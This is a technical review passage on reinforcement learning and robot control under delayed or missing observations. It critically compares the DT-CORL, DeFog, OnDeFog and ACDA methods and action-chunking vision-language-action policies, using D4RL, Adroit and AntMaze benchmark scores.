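Two-stage CQL's clearest win is on Hopper's medium-replay log at a constant delay of 4 steps, where it scores 110.1 against DT-CORL's 99.4. Under random delays, it also beats DT-CORL on Walker2d's medium-replay log at all three maximum delays (94.9, 97.7 and 95.3 against 93.0, 90.9 and 91.8). Seven of its 13 wins are on medium-replay logs. Its worst results on Hopper are on the expert and medium-expert logs, where it scores below 50 at 8 steps. One possible reason is that prediction errors lead the robot into states slightly off its usual path, and a medium-replay log contains many of those states while an expert log contains few. DT-CORL's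 penalty may compensate for narrow data by keeping the policy close to actions that worked.

Most of two-stage CQL's other wins are too small to interpret. DT-CORL's scores rise from 79.4 to 85.0 on Hopper's medium log when the delay doubles from 4 steps to 8, and from 112.0 to 118.1 on Walker2d's medium-expert log when it doubles from 8 to 16. Since a longer delay cannot make the task easier, variation in training alone can evidently produce differences of about six points. The reported standard deviations understate this uncertainty, since they are all 1.5 or less for these four scores.

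### How strong are the two-stage baselines?

Two-stage IQL performs suspiciously badly. Tarasov and colleagues report that IQL without delay scores 67.5, 97.4 and 107.4 on Hopper's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs. With a predictor and a 4-step delay, it scores between 24 and 28 on all three. DT-CORL scores between 79 and 113 with the same type of predictor, so the predictions can support good performance on Hopper.

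Zhan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the exponential weights that IQL gives to logged actions, which can turn a small error in a value estimate into a large error in the policy. If prediction errors were the cause, however, the scores should fall as the delay grows and predictions get worse. On Hopper's medium log they stay nearly flat, at 27.7, 29.3 and 25.4. Poor settings would explain scores that are low at every delay. Tarasov and colleagues found that IQL settings copied from the original code sometimes performed much worse in their own version, which uses a different software framework, and they name Hopper as an example.

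They also describe CQL as extremely sensitive to its settings and implementation, and had to tune it separately for each group of tasks. Zhan and colleagues list settings for DT-CORL and the predictors but not for CQL or IQL, so readers cannot check whether the baselines were tuned comparably.

It is also unclear what data the two-stage baselines trained on. When Zhan and colleagues argue against two-stage pipelines, they describe an offline algorithm that learns from the original delay-free rows. But when they discuss their results, they write that Belief-CQL's critic learned from precomputed predictions. If the second account is correct, two-stage CQL also trained through predicted states, and its gap to DT-CORL would mostly reflect the difference between CQL and a behaviour penalty.

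### The hand tasks

A robot hand is a harder test for a predictor, because touching an object slightly early or late can change what follows. Zhan and colleagues compared DT-CORL with relabelled CQL and two-stage CQL on the expert logs for three Adroit tasks. The table shows the scores under constant delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps, with delay-free scores from Tarasov and colleagues in the last two columns.

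| Task | DT-CORL | Two-stage CQL | Relabelled CQL | Cloning, no delay | CQL, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 86.4 / 77.5 / 66.4 | 50.4 / 26.6 / 19.4 | 20.1 / 4.4 / −0.7 | 109.7 | −1.4 |
| Door | 102.6 / 100.7 / 93.0 | 97.6 / 83.4 / 67.9 | 79.0 / 61.7 / 40.1 | 105.4 | −0.3 |
| Hammer | 114.5 / 110.1 / 105.2 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 126.8 | 0.3 |

Hammer has the largest gap in the evaluation, with DT-CORL above 105 and both CQL baselines near zero. But CQL also scores 0.3 on this task without delay, so the gap is probably due to CQL and not to how the methods handle latency. Tarasov and colleagues report that copied settings also performed badly for CQL on the Adroit tasks. On Door, the delayed CQL baselines score far above the delay-free CQL in the library, so the two implementations must differ in a way that affects scores.

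Cloning would have been a more informative baseline. It solves all three tasks without delay, as does IQL, with scores of 128.1, 106.7 and 128.7. The hand-task results don't include either method under delay. A policy cloned from the expert log and joined to the same transformer might score about as well as DT-CORL, without a critic or training on predicted states.

DT-CORL's scores show that the transformer can handle tasks that involve contact. With a delay of 16 steps, DT-CORL still achieves 88% of delay-free cloning's score on Door, 83% on Hammer and 61% on Pen. The method works at these delays even though the smoothness assumptions behind the theory do not hold for these tasks.

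### The mazes

Zhan and colleagues compared DT-CORL on AntMaze with relabelled versions of cloning, CQL and COMBO, an offline algorithm that also trains on transitions generated by a learned model. The scores below are success rates for constant delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps.

| Maze | DT-CORL | Relabelled cloning | Relabelled CQL | Relabelled COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.3 / 76.7 / 40.0 | 60.7 / 62.3 / 31.0 | 72.3 / 44.0 / 12.7 | 76.0 / 37.0 / 13.3 |
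| Small, diverse log | 65.3 / 62.0 / 32.0 | 69.0 / 58.7 / 30.0 | 27.7 / 23.7 / 22.0 | 26.0 / 19.0 / 23.0 |
| Medium | 1.3 / 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 1.7 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 1.7 / 4.7 | 6.3 / 5.7 / 3.0 |
| Large | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.3 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 1.3 / 1.0 |

DT-CORL does best in the small maze, though its success rate halves as the delay grows from 4 to 16 steps. On the diverse log, relabelled cloning is within four points of DT-CORL at every constant delay and beats it at 4 steps.

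Every method scores below 10 in the medium and large mazes, including under random delays. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need methods designed for reaching goals. Yet some ordinary offline algorithms do well in the medium maze when there is no delay. Tarasov and colleagues report scores of 65.8 for both CQL and IQL and 89.5 for ReBRAC, although TD3+BC scores 0.3. DT-CORL's failure in the medium maze could therefore come from how it learns from the log and have little to do with delay.

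Relabelled CQL could have failed for at least two reasons. The action history may have made a hard task impossible, or the settings may have been wrong, since CQL needed a critic with five hidden layers on AntMaze but did worse elsewhere with that many. The AntMaze comparison leaves out two-stage CQL and two-stage IQL, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

The AntMaze comparison by Zhan and colleagues includes an online method, DFBT-SAC, which they misprint as "DBPT-SAC". It is named after the transformer in *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*. Trained on the fixed log, it scores zero in every maze at every delay. This result was likely even without delay, because SAC has no protection against overestimating the value of actions missing from the log. SAC-N, which adapts SAC to offline learning by using many critics, also scores zero in all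 six AntMaze tasks of the delay-free benchmark. Zhan and colleagues claim in their abstract that DT-CORL outperforms state-of-the-art delayed methods, but the only support in their published tables comes from AntMaze, where the competing method was very unlikely to score above zero.

### Joint and separate training

One experiment by Zhan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training the belief model and the policy together. It compares DT-CORL on Hopper with a variant whose belief model they trained beforehand and kept fixed while the policy learned. DT-CORL's scores in this comparison equal its averages over the four Hopper logs, so the variant's scores are presumably averages over the same logs. The first row of the table adds the corresponding averages for two-stage CQL.

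| Method, constant delay | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage CQL | 89.9 | 59.8 | 55.2 |
| Separately trained variant | 92.1 | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| DT-CORL | 101.2 | 102.8 | 98.5 |

With a delay of 8 steps, DT-CORL scores 43 points higher than two-stage CQL, and the separately trained variant closes half of that gap. At 16 steps, the variant closes less than a third. Joint training appears to add 9 points at 4 steps, 21 at 8 and 30 at 16. Under random delays, the corresponding differences are 10, 12 and 21 points. Both this advantage and the prediction errors grow with the delay, which fits the idea that joint training helps the policy cope with those errors.

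The paper does not make clear how DT-CORL differs from the variant whose belief model is fixed after pretraining. If DT-CORL's belief model is also fixed, as its settings suggest, the variant must differ in another way, perhaps by training its policy on true states, and the experiment would measure the benefit of training on predicted states. If DT-CORL's belief model does keep learning, the benefit could come from the predictor's extra training. The table also gives no spreads and covers only one robot. Zhan and colleagues call joint optimisation "essential" in their abstract, which is too strong for a difference of 9 points out of 101 at the shortest delay.

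### HalfCheetah in milliseconds

HalfCheetah's scores collapse at delays that the other two robots tolerate. A HalfCheetah that stood still would score about 2.3, because its raw return would be zero and a random policy's is −280. At a delay of 16 steps, DT-CORL scores between 5 and 9, so the robot barely moves forward. Two-stage CQL scores 1.5 on the expert log, which is lower than the score for standing still.

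However, a control step lasts 50 ms on HalfCheetah and 8 ms on the other robots. Zhan and colleagues also tested the medium logs at 32 and 64 steps, so the robots can be compared at similar latencies.

| Robot | TD3+BC, no delay | DT-CORL as the latency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 60.4 | 71.8 at 128 ms, 13.8 at 256 ms, 2.8 at 512 ms |
| Walker2d | 82.7 | 86.8 at 128 ms, 60.0 at 256 ms, 21.4 at 512 ms |
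| HalfCheetah | 48.1 | 47.4 at 200 ms, 27.8 at 400 ms, 6.4 at 800 ms |

When delay is measured in milliseconds, HalfCheetah tolerates it about as well as Walker2d and better than Hopper. With 200 ms of latency, it runs about as well as TD3+BC does with none. At least on the medium log, then, HalfCheetah looks fragile at 8 and 16 steps largely because delay is counted in steps rather than milliseconds.

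Delay lowers HalfCheetah scores more when the logs contain faster running. On the medium-expert log, TD3+BC scores 90.8 without delay, but DT-CORL scores only 44.7 with a 4-step delay. That is about the same as its score on the medium log, so the expert half of the data adds almost nothing at that latency.

The loss is avoidable even with the longer steps. Among the methods Zhan lists that were trained online under delay, the two best on HalfCheetah reach 73% and 74% of SAC's undelayed score when the delay is 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Those methods train on action histories produced by their own policies, while DT-CORL can learn only from the log.

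More data might help. Zhan and colleagues trained on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of HalfCheetah's medium log, with a delay of 8 steps. DT-CORL scored 9.8, 12.0, 15.3 and 27.8, and two-stage CQL scored 3.1, 3.8, 4.1 and 8.9. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the baselines improve only mildly with more data, but both methods' scores nearly tripled. The last quarter of the log added 12.5 points to DT-CORL's score, more than twice as much as the previous two quarters combined. One policy produced the whole log, so there is no obvious reason for the last quarter to be special. Either the result is noisy, or the predictions pass an accuracy threshold above which the robot can keep running. Either way, these scores are no evidence that a million rows are enough.

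### Random delays are shorter delays

Many HalfCheetah scores are higher with random delays than with constant ones. On the medium log, DT-CORL scores 6.4 at a constant delay of 16 steps and 38.4 at random delays of up to 16. On the expert log, it scores 20.6 at a constant delay of 4 steps and 85.1 at random delays of up to 4. The random delays are uniform, so they average only 8.5 and 2.5 steps. The table compares constant and random delays with nearly the same average.

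| HalfCheetah log | Constant 4 | Random, average 4.5 | Constant 8 | Random, average 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47.4 | 47.5 | 27.8 | 38.4 |
| Medium-replay | 43.6 | 43.3 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Medium-expert | 44.7 | 44.3 | 21.3 | 31.7 |
| Expert | 20.6 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

At an average delay of about 4 steps, the type of delay makes almost no difference on the first three logs, but scores on the expert log are lower under random delays. At about 8 steps, scores are 1 to 11 points higher under random delays. A controller under random delay sometimes receives a nearly current observation, which may matter more when the average delay is long. Most of the improvement still comes from the shorter average, which is also Zhan and colleagues' explanation. When they varied the shape of the delay distribution on Hopper but kept the average fixed, scores stayed between 77 and 86.

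### Half a second on Hopper

On Hopper's medium dataset, the score drops from 71.8 at a constant delay of 16 steps to 13.8 at 32 and 2.8 at 64. At 64 steps, two-stage CQL and two-stage IQL both score 2.7, so the choice of method no longer matters. The expert collects that much reward in about 28 steps, so the robot has probably fallen or is about to fall by the time its first observation arrives, as with DFBT at that delay. A better predictor could not prevent this.

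The methods differ much more clearly on Walker2d, where the robot can lean further without ending the episode. With a delay of 32 steps, DT-CORL scores 60.0, two-stage IQL 12.0 and two-stage CQL 7.5. With 64 steps, the scores are 21.4, 10.5 and 5.3. These are the strongest results for DT-CORL at long delays, though they come from a single log.

### Nearly deterministic simulators

All these simulators are close to deterministic, so almost all of the loss after the start of a run is avoidable. The tests mainly measure how well a method predicts and how well it tolerates its own errors. Random delays make the age of an observation uncertain, but they add no randomness to the robot's motion.

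The evaluation doesn't test the main theoretical weakness of DT-CORL's objective, which is that it treats predicted states as real. This weakness would matter when a cautious action is best, such as for a robot on slippery ground or a car near a pedestrian who might step out. Adding noise to the simulated motors, as Lee and colleagues did for an online method, would be a simple first test. The evaluation also appears to leave out the transformer's computing time.

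DT-CORL seems not to have been independently replicated yet, so the evidence for it comes from the group that developed it. In a comparison on the same three locomotion robots, Lee and colleagues used DFBT as their recent model-based baseline and copied its scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it. Zhan and colleagues have released their code, so others could add delay-free scores and a two-stage version of TD3+BC or ReBRAC.

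## What if the delay is unknown, changes, or observations never arrive?

Compensating for the wrong delay can be worse than not compensating at all. Take the integrator $s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)$ with a gain of 0.8 and a controller designed for a delay of two steps. The controller estimates the present position by adding its last two commands to the position it received. If that position is only one step old, it already includes the older command, so the controller counts that command twice. The swings in position then grow by about 7% per step, whereas the same policy without compensation is stable at this delay. If the received position is three steps old, the controller leaves one command out, and the swings grow at about the same rate.

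What a controller can do about a varying delay depends on what it knows:

- **Known bound.** The delay varies, but the engineer knows a maximum that it never exceeds.
- **Time-stamped random delay.** Each observation carries the time of its measurement, so the controller can work out its age on arrival.
- **Unobservable delay.** The controller has to act without knowing the delay. This is the normal situation for commands, since a controller sends a command before anyone can know how long it will take to arrive.
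- **Lost observation.** The measurement never arrives, and the controller has only older ones until another gets through. No maximum age exists.

A single wireless link can combine several of these.

### Waiting for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to make the random delay constant. If the delay never exceeds 16 steps, the controller can hold every observation until it is 16 steps old, or the machine can hold every command until 16 steps after the observation that led to it. Any method for constant delays then works unchanged, and the integrator's controller always adds the right number of commands.

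The drawback is that every decision uses information as old as the worst case. The sticky coin, which stays on the same side with probability 0.95, shows roughly how large this drawback is. Suppose observations of every age from 1 to 16 steps are equally common. The safe action still gives a reward of 0.7, and the value without delay is 10.

| What the controller does | Value |
|---|---|
| Uses each observation and its age | 7.60 |
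| Uses each observation but knows only how common each age is | 7.29 |
| Waits until each observation is 16 steps old | 7.00 |

Here, waiting is worse than not knowing the age at all.

For robots, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, measured how much performance falls under a longer constant delay for BPQL, the online method that gives its policy the augmented state. They trained it separately for each delay, with and without random action noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of each action's range.

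| Robot | Noise | 3 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | none | 8,159 | 5,962 | 3,903 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.5% | 8,281 | 5,326 | 4,158 |
| Humanoid | none | 5,266 | 5,283 | 3,639 |
| Humanoid | 2.5% | 5,292 | 5,393 | 740 |

If a network usually takes 3 steps but occasionally takes 24, buffering to 24 steps would halve HalfCheetah's return. The noisy humanoid would lose 86% of its return, although it loses nothing at 12 steps. Results at 24 steps varied widely between evaluations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

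An engineer could choose a lower bound that holds most of the time and accept occasional violations. Wikman and colleagues tried this and found that it raised returns on some tasks but lowered them or led to unexpected behaviour on others.

### What DT-CORL assumes about the delay

Zhan and colleagues seem to give conflicting accounts of whether DT-CORL needs to know the delay. They write in their conclusion that it assumes "known, fixed delays" and leave unknown and time-varying delays to future work. But they also describe it as robust across delay distributions without prior knowledge of the true delay process.

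The second claim rests on a test with Hopper's medium log that varied only the shape of the delay distribution, keeping the maximum delay at 16 steps and the mean at 8. DT-CORL scored 79.3 with uniform delays, 82.1 with Gaussian, 85.8 with exponential and 77.4 with binomial. On the same log, it scored 85.0 at a constant delay of 8 steps and 71.8 at a constant delay of 16.

The shape of the distribution therefore seems to matter little, at least for this robot and log. The order of the scores is hard to interpret, because the binomial distribution has the lowest score even though it is the closest of the four to a constant delay of 8. With these values, it stays mostly within a few steps of 8. Training variation could account for most of the differences in score.

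The controller in this test did not need the delay distribution, but it was probably given the age of each observation. If it had waited for the maximum delay every time, random delays would have given the same scores as constant ones. On HalfCheetah, however, DT-CORL often scores much higher with random delays than with a constant delay equal to their maximum, so it must benefit from fresher observations. The transformer predicts every state between the observation and the present. If an observation is labeled as five steps old, the controller can supply five actions and use the fifth prediction. Without a time stamp, it would have no way to select the right prediction and could make the same mistake as the integrator's controller.

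The test also doesn't cover delays above 16 steps or delays that come in bursts. If each observation's delay is drawn independently, bursts are rare and newer observations often arrive before older ones. With uniform delays of 1 to 16 steps, the newest observation to have arrived is only 4.7 steps old on average. On a congested network, many observations in a row can be late and still arrive in order.

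### DeFog: hiding frames in a clean log

DeFog, by Hu and colleagues, trains policies on clean D4RL logs for a deployment in which observations go missing. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states, actions and desired returns. DeFog inserts artificial gaps into the training data, gives the model the age of the last observation as an input, and adds a second stage of training.

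To create the gaps, DeFog marks each row of the log as dropped with a fixed probability, except for the first row of each run. It then replaces the state in a dropped row with the last state before the gap, and leaves the actions alone. For the cart's log, dropping steps 2 and 3 gives:

| Step | Logged state | State in the input | Age | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
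| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeFog relabels the data with a random delay instead of a constant one. Every 100 training steps, it draws a new set of gaps, so the same row appears with many different ages. The desired return also goes stale during a gap, because the controller doesn't receive rewards either. The machine keeps a running total of rewards, so the total that arrives with the next frame includes those from the gap.

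To give the network the age, DeFog learns a vector for each number of missing frames and adds the matching one to the encoded state and return. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues instead labelled each repeated state with the time it was measured, so that the network could calculate the age by subtraction. This did worse on all nine locomotion logs, and much worse on four of them. It may therefore help to give a network information directly, even when the network could derive it.

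In the second stage, DeFog freezes the transformer and continues to train only the age vectors and the layers that output the action. This stage runs for 20,000 steps on the same log, after 100,000 in the main stage. Hu and colleagues say that they typically hide more frames in the second stage, but in their settings for the nine locomotion logs, the share of hidden frames rises only for Hopper's medium log, from 50% to 80%. It stays the same for the other eight, so any benefit there must come from the extra training and not from hiding more frames.

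### How far DeFog gets with missing frames

The tests use drop rates from 0% to 90%. If each frame is dropped independently with probability $p$, the latest observation is $p/(1-p)$ steps old on average, and the chance that it is at least $n$ steps old is $p^n$.

| Drop rate | Average age in steps | Current observation available | At least 8 steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% of steps | 0.4% |
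| 67% | 2 | 33% | 4% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 43% |

On Walker2d's expert log, DeFog's return barely falls as the drop rate rises to 80%. It matches the ordinary Decision Transformer when no frames are missing, even where it trained with 80% of frames hidden. On each of the nine logs, the second stage either helped or made no difference, with the clearest gains at high drop rates on Hopper's medium log and Walker2d's expert log.

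HalfCheetah is harder for DeFog, as it is for DT-CORL. On the expert log, DeFog beats the online method from *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* at drop rates below 50%, but does worse at the highest rates. Hu and colleagues suggest that the expert log covers too narrow a range of behaviour. On the medium and medium-replay logs, the two methods perform about equally overall, although only the online method was trained by interacting with a delayed environment.

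In another test, a HalfCheetah policy received only the first observation. It kept running smoothly for more than 24 frames, which is 1.2 seconds if each frame is one control step. A regular gait on flat ground makes this easier, because the robot can repeat a pattern of actions with little correction.

DeFog outperformed the Decision Transformer and two other offline methods, CQL and BCQ, on three Atari games. In some of the games, it was ahead even with no missing frames.

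Most of these comparisons favour DeFog because the other offline methods trained on complete data. Hu and colleagues ran one fairer test by training TD3+BC with half of the frames hidden. Hiding frames helped slightly on Hopper and Walker2d at high drop rates, but the policy collapsed on HalfCheetah and was far behind DeFog everywhere. Hu and colleagues conclude that masking alone is not enough. But standard TD3+BC receives a single state and no past actions, so it couldn't have inferred how the robot had moved during a gap. We therefore can't tell from this test whether DeFog's advantage comes from the transformer or simply from the action history.

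Some of their other experiments help to explain what matters in training:

- Filling the gaps with zeros instead of the last state was hardly better than no masking at all. Adding noise to the last state made DeFog worse.
- Keeping the same gaps throughout training, so that the network never received 50% to 90% of the states, gave similar results on most logs. It did hurt on the medium-replay logs of HalfCheetah and Hopper, which are smaller.
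- When gaps came in bursts during training, the policy did about as well as one trained with independent gaps at the rate that applied within a burst. The length of the gaps seems to matter more than the overall share of missing frames.
- Training the network to predict the actual state as well as the action hurt performance significantly on four of the nine logs. Predicting the state, the return and the action together did not.

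The last result matters when choosing between belief models and relabelling. DeFog can handle old observations without explicitly estimating the present state, and learning to estimate it in the same network can interfere. DT-CORL avoids this conflict by using a separate network for the prediction.

The training drop rates also differ between logs, from 50% for HalfCheetah's expert data to 90% for the other two robots' expert data. If Hu and colleagues chose these rates by testing policies in the simulator, an engineer with only a log could not do the same.

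### Lost frames, late frames and the claim to be first

Hu and colleagues consider lost frames a harder problem than late ones, but this depends on what an observation contains. If it contains the complete state, the controller needs only the newest observation and the actions taken since. An older state adds nothing, so losing a frame leaves the controller with the same information as receiving it after a newer one. If the observation is a single camera image, a late frame can still help, for instance by revealing how fast something was moving.

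Lost frames also leave permanent holes in an online learner's data, but a delay-free log has no holes to begin with.

Random loss is easier to handle than constant delay in one respect, because the policy still gets some current observations and can use them to correct its course. Even at a drop rate of 80%, it gets one about every five steps, but with a constant delay of four steps, it never gets one. DeFog's published tests cover only dropped frames, so they don't establish how well it would handle a constant delay. They also assume that the robot carries out each action immediately. The same training method could prepare the policy for a four-step delay by giving every row the state from four steps earlier and an age of 4.

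Zhan and colleagues call DT-CORL the first framework to learn delay-robust policies solely from delay-free data, but they do not cite DeFog. Their claim holds if it refers to observations that always arrive late and to training a critic through predicted states. It is too broad if it refers to learning offline from clean data to act on old observations, because DeFog did that in 2023 on logs from the same benchmark and the same three robots. A comparison with DeFog would have been possible, and more informative than the comparison with the online method that DT-CORL beat in the mazes.

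### Adding online practice to DeFog

The log limits how good an offline policy can be, so *OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) continues DeFog's training in the simulator. It keeps the artificial gaps and the age input but omits the stage with the frozen transformer, because that stage brought no substantial benefit in this method.

OnDeFog first trains on the log for 5,000 steps and fills a buffer with the log's best runs. It then collects 1,500 new episodes. Each new episode replaces the oldest run in the buffer, and the network trains for 300 steps before the next one. To encourage exploration, OnDeFog sets the policy's target return to twice the best possible return. Before training on an episode, it replaces this target with the return the policy achieved.

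The extra practice has mixed results. On the medium-replay logs, which contain many poor runs, OnDeFog matches or beats DeFog on Hopper and Walker2d but does worse on HalfCheetah. On the medium logs, it is generally slightly worse than DeFog except on Hopper. Yotsufuji and colleagues suggest that exploration failed to find better runs than those in the log, so the new episodes lowered the quality of the buffer. At high drop rates, OnDeFog is more robust than an online Decision Transformer trained without gaps, but at low rates it is equal or slightly worse.

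These results give little evidence on whether practising under delay would help. For simplicity, Yotsufuji and colleagues assume that no frames go missing while the policy collects new episodes, and they add the gaps afterwards. The policy therefore acts with complete information, so the training data never include the mistakes it would make when frames are missing. Clean logs also lack these mistakes. Online training could supply them, but OnDeFog doesn't use it this way.

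### ACDA: preparing an action for every possible delay

For commands that take an unknown time to arrive, Wikman and colleagues have the controller send a table of actions instead of a single action. Each row is for a different arrival time, and when the table arrives, the machine uses the row that matches the actual delay.

Suppose the machine sends an observation at step 17, and the controller's reply arrives at step 20. The total delay is three steps, so the machine carries out the first action in the third row. If nothing newer arrives at steps 21 and 22, it continues with the second and third actions in that row. The machine measures the delay with its own clock, which doesn't need to be synchronised with the controller's. It discards replies that arrive out of order or later than the last row allows.

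To fill in the third row, the controller has to estimate the state at step 20, which depends on the commands that the machine carries out at steps 17, 18 and 19. The controller doesn't know what those commands will be, because several of its earlier replies may still be on their way. ACDA, the learning algorithm Wikman and colleagues built for this setup, assumes that if this reply takes three steps, the previous ones did too. It then looks up the corresponding entries in the tables it sent earlier. The commands it finds are exactly right for a constant delay and usually close if the delay changes slowly, but the method fails at the start of a sudden spike.

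ACDA then encodes the observed state and uses a learned model of the dynamics to update this encoding once for each assumed command. The result represents the whole distribution of possible states, and the policy chooses an action from it without drawing a sample. DT-CORL's policy acts on a single predicted state. With the fair coin, a policy like ACDA's could learn to choose a safe action because its input represents both sides as equally likely.

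Wikman and colleagues trained ACDA online for a million steps per task, with the delay present. They added 5% noise to the actions because the simulators are otherwise deterministic. Some delays came from a recording of 100,000 packet delays on a university library's WiFi, and others came from a simulated queue. The table compares ACDA's returns with those of the best method that buffers to the worst-case delay. The returns are the best averages reached during training.

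| Robot | WiFi, best buffered method | WiFi, ACDA | Queue, best buffered method | Queue, ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,423 | 4,381 | 3,074 | 2,898 |
| Humanoid | 1,008 | 5,606 | 5,435 | 5,806 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,159 | 8,369 | 4,661 | 5,898 |
| Hopper | 2,825 | 3,203 | 3,036 | 3,123 |
| Walker2d | 2,696 | 4,425 | 3,548 | 4,562 |

ACDA's lead is much larger on the WiFi recording, where consecutive delays are similar. The queue's delays fluctuate more, which makes ACDA's estimates of earlier replies less reliable. Buffering lowers scores especially sharply on the WiFi recording. For HalfCheetah, SAC acting on the latest observation without compensating for delay scored 3,325, slightly more than BPQL with buffering.

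Part of ACDA's lead comes from its competitors having to assume a pessimistic bound on the delay. When Wikman and colleagues also let them assume a lower or an average delay, ACDA was still best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern. But choosing the right assumed delay for each task requires testing several, while ACDA adapts by itself.

### Observations that arrive out of order

When a single observation doesn't reveal the whole state, discarding older observations loses information. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with time-stamped observations that can arrive out of order. Its method builds on Dreamer, which learns a world model, a network that summarises past observations in an internal state and predicts how that state changes with each action.

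Suppose at step 10 a robot has received the camera images from steps 6, 7 and 9, but not the one from step 8. The method updates its internal state with the image wherever it has one and uses the model's prediction otherwise. It uses the images up to step 7, predicts step 8, corrects its state with the image from step 9 and predicts step 10. If the missing image arrives at step 11, the method goes back to its saved estimate for step 7 and repeats the calculation with the new image.

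Going back is necessary because the latest estimate may have lost information needed to use the late image. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a system whose state depends on whether the number of ones observed so far is odd or even. While one observation is missing, odd and even are equally likely, whatever the other observations were. When it arrives, the controller can tell which is correct only if it can still add up the others. The method therefore stores every observation since the earliest missing one. If the maximum delay is known, the number stored never exceeds that maximum.

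The policy trains on the estimates it would have had at each moment, including the gaps, while the world model trains on complete sequences. The observations must therefore arrive eventually, so that the learner can put them in order after each episode. The learner also stores the delays with the data so that it can reproduce the gaps later.

Karamzade and colleagues report that a policy trained on a wide range of delays did significantly better when the delays at deployment were shorter, and lost very little when they were longer. A method that buffered to the old maximum delay could not have gained from the shorter delays. The result supports training on a wider range of delays than the engineer expects, but it applies to a policy that was trained under delay, and it doesn't guarantee robustness to delays of any length.

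### What a delay-free log could supply

Although ACDA and the filtering method both train through interaction, much of what they learn doesn't depend on it.

| Ingredient | Available from a delay-free log? |
|---|---|
| DeFog's artificial gaps and age input | Yes, DeFog already trains this way |
| ACDA's model of the dynamics | Yes, it needs only a state, the actions that followed and a later state |
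| The world model used for filtering | Yes, it trains on complete sequences in the right order |
| A realistic pattern of delays | No, but an engineer can record one separately |
| Runs in which the delayed policy makes its own mistakes | No |

Recording delays separately is easier than collecting delayed robot data. Wikman and colleagues measured packet delays on a real network, without involving the robot, and replayed them in a simulator. An engineer could also replay such a recording over a delay-free log, hiding each state until it would have arrived. The training data would then contain realistic bursts of delay, which independent random delays lack. This assumes that the delays don't depend on what the robot does, which would be false for a robot that drives away from its WiFi router.

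Training the policies offline would require further changes. ACDA's critic has no protection against overestimating actions missing from the log, so it would need a penalty like those in CQL or TD3+BC. Dreamer trains its policy on sequences generated by the world model, and offline these sequences could lead to states where the model has no data and its predictions are wrong.

ACDA's guess about earlier commands would be the hardest part to train. A log records which commands moved the machine, so training on it never exposes a model to wrong guesses. One could calculate which tables the current policy would have sent during a logged run, but the machine did not carry out the actions in them, so the log doesn't contain the resulting states.

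## How do robots trained on recorded demonstrations cope with slow inference?

Robots that learn from demonstrations also train on data without delay and then act late. A person steers the robot through a task, or performs it with a hand-held gripper, and the recording pairs each camera image with the movement at that moment. The trained policy, however, needs time to turn an image into a movement. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured a total latency of 109 ms on a stationary robot and 139 ms on a mobile one, although both needed a new command every 20 ms. They also cite a VLA with 7 billion parameters that took 321 ms even after its developers optimised it for speed.

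Most of these policies learn by imitation, without rewards or a critic. Their results are therefore evidence about how policies trained on static data cope with latency, but not about how latency affects learned value estimates. The results include tests on physical robots, which the DT-CORL evaluation lacks.

### Which actions arrive out of date

An action chunk lets the robot keep moving while the policy computes. For example, if the robot needs an action every 20 ms and inference takes 100 ms, the policy might produce chunks of 50 actions and start a new computation every 25 steps.

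| Time | Step | Action the robot carries out | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | From the old chunk | Starts with the image from step 0 |
| 20–80 ms | 1–4 | From the old chunk | Continues |
| 100 ms | 5 | From the new chunk, its action for step 5 | Finishes |
| 120–480 ms | 6–24 | From the new chunk | None |
| 500 ms | 25 | From the new chunk | Starts with the image from step 25 |
| 600 ms | 30 | From the next chunk, its action for step 30 | Finishes |

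The new chunk's actions for steps 0 to 4 are already out of date when it arrives. If the robot carried them out, every movement would come 100 ms late. Skipping them keeps the robot on schedule but uses up more of the chunk. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with chunks of 12 actions, of which the robot carries out eight. With a delay of four steps, it skips the first four actions and carries out the remaining eight, including four it would otherwise have discarded.

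Skipping doesn't make the information any newer. The robot acts on an image that is five steps old at step 5 and 29 steps (580 ms) old by step 29. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), if inference takes $d$ steps and a new inference starts every $e$ steps, each action is based on an observation between $d$ and $d+e$ steps old. Most of that age comes from the length of the chunk, so a chunking robot acts on old images even when inference is instant.

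Delays measured in steps are not quite comparable between papers, because papers convert milliseconds to steps differently. For a latency of exactly 100 ms and a step of 20 ms, Black, Galliker and Levine's formula gives a delay of 5. *FASTER* (2026) rounds up and subtracts one, which gives 4. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) rounds down and adds one, which gives 6.

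### What a chunk assumes about the skipped actions

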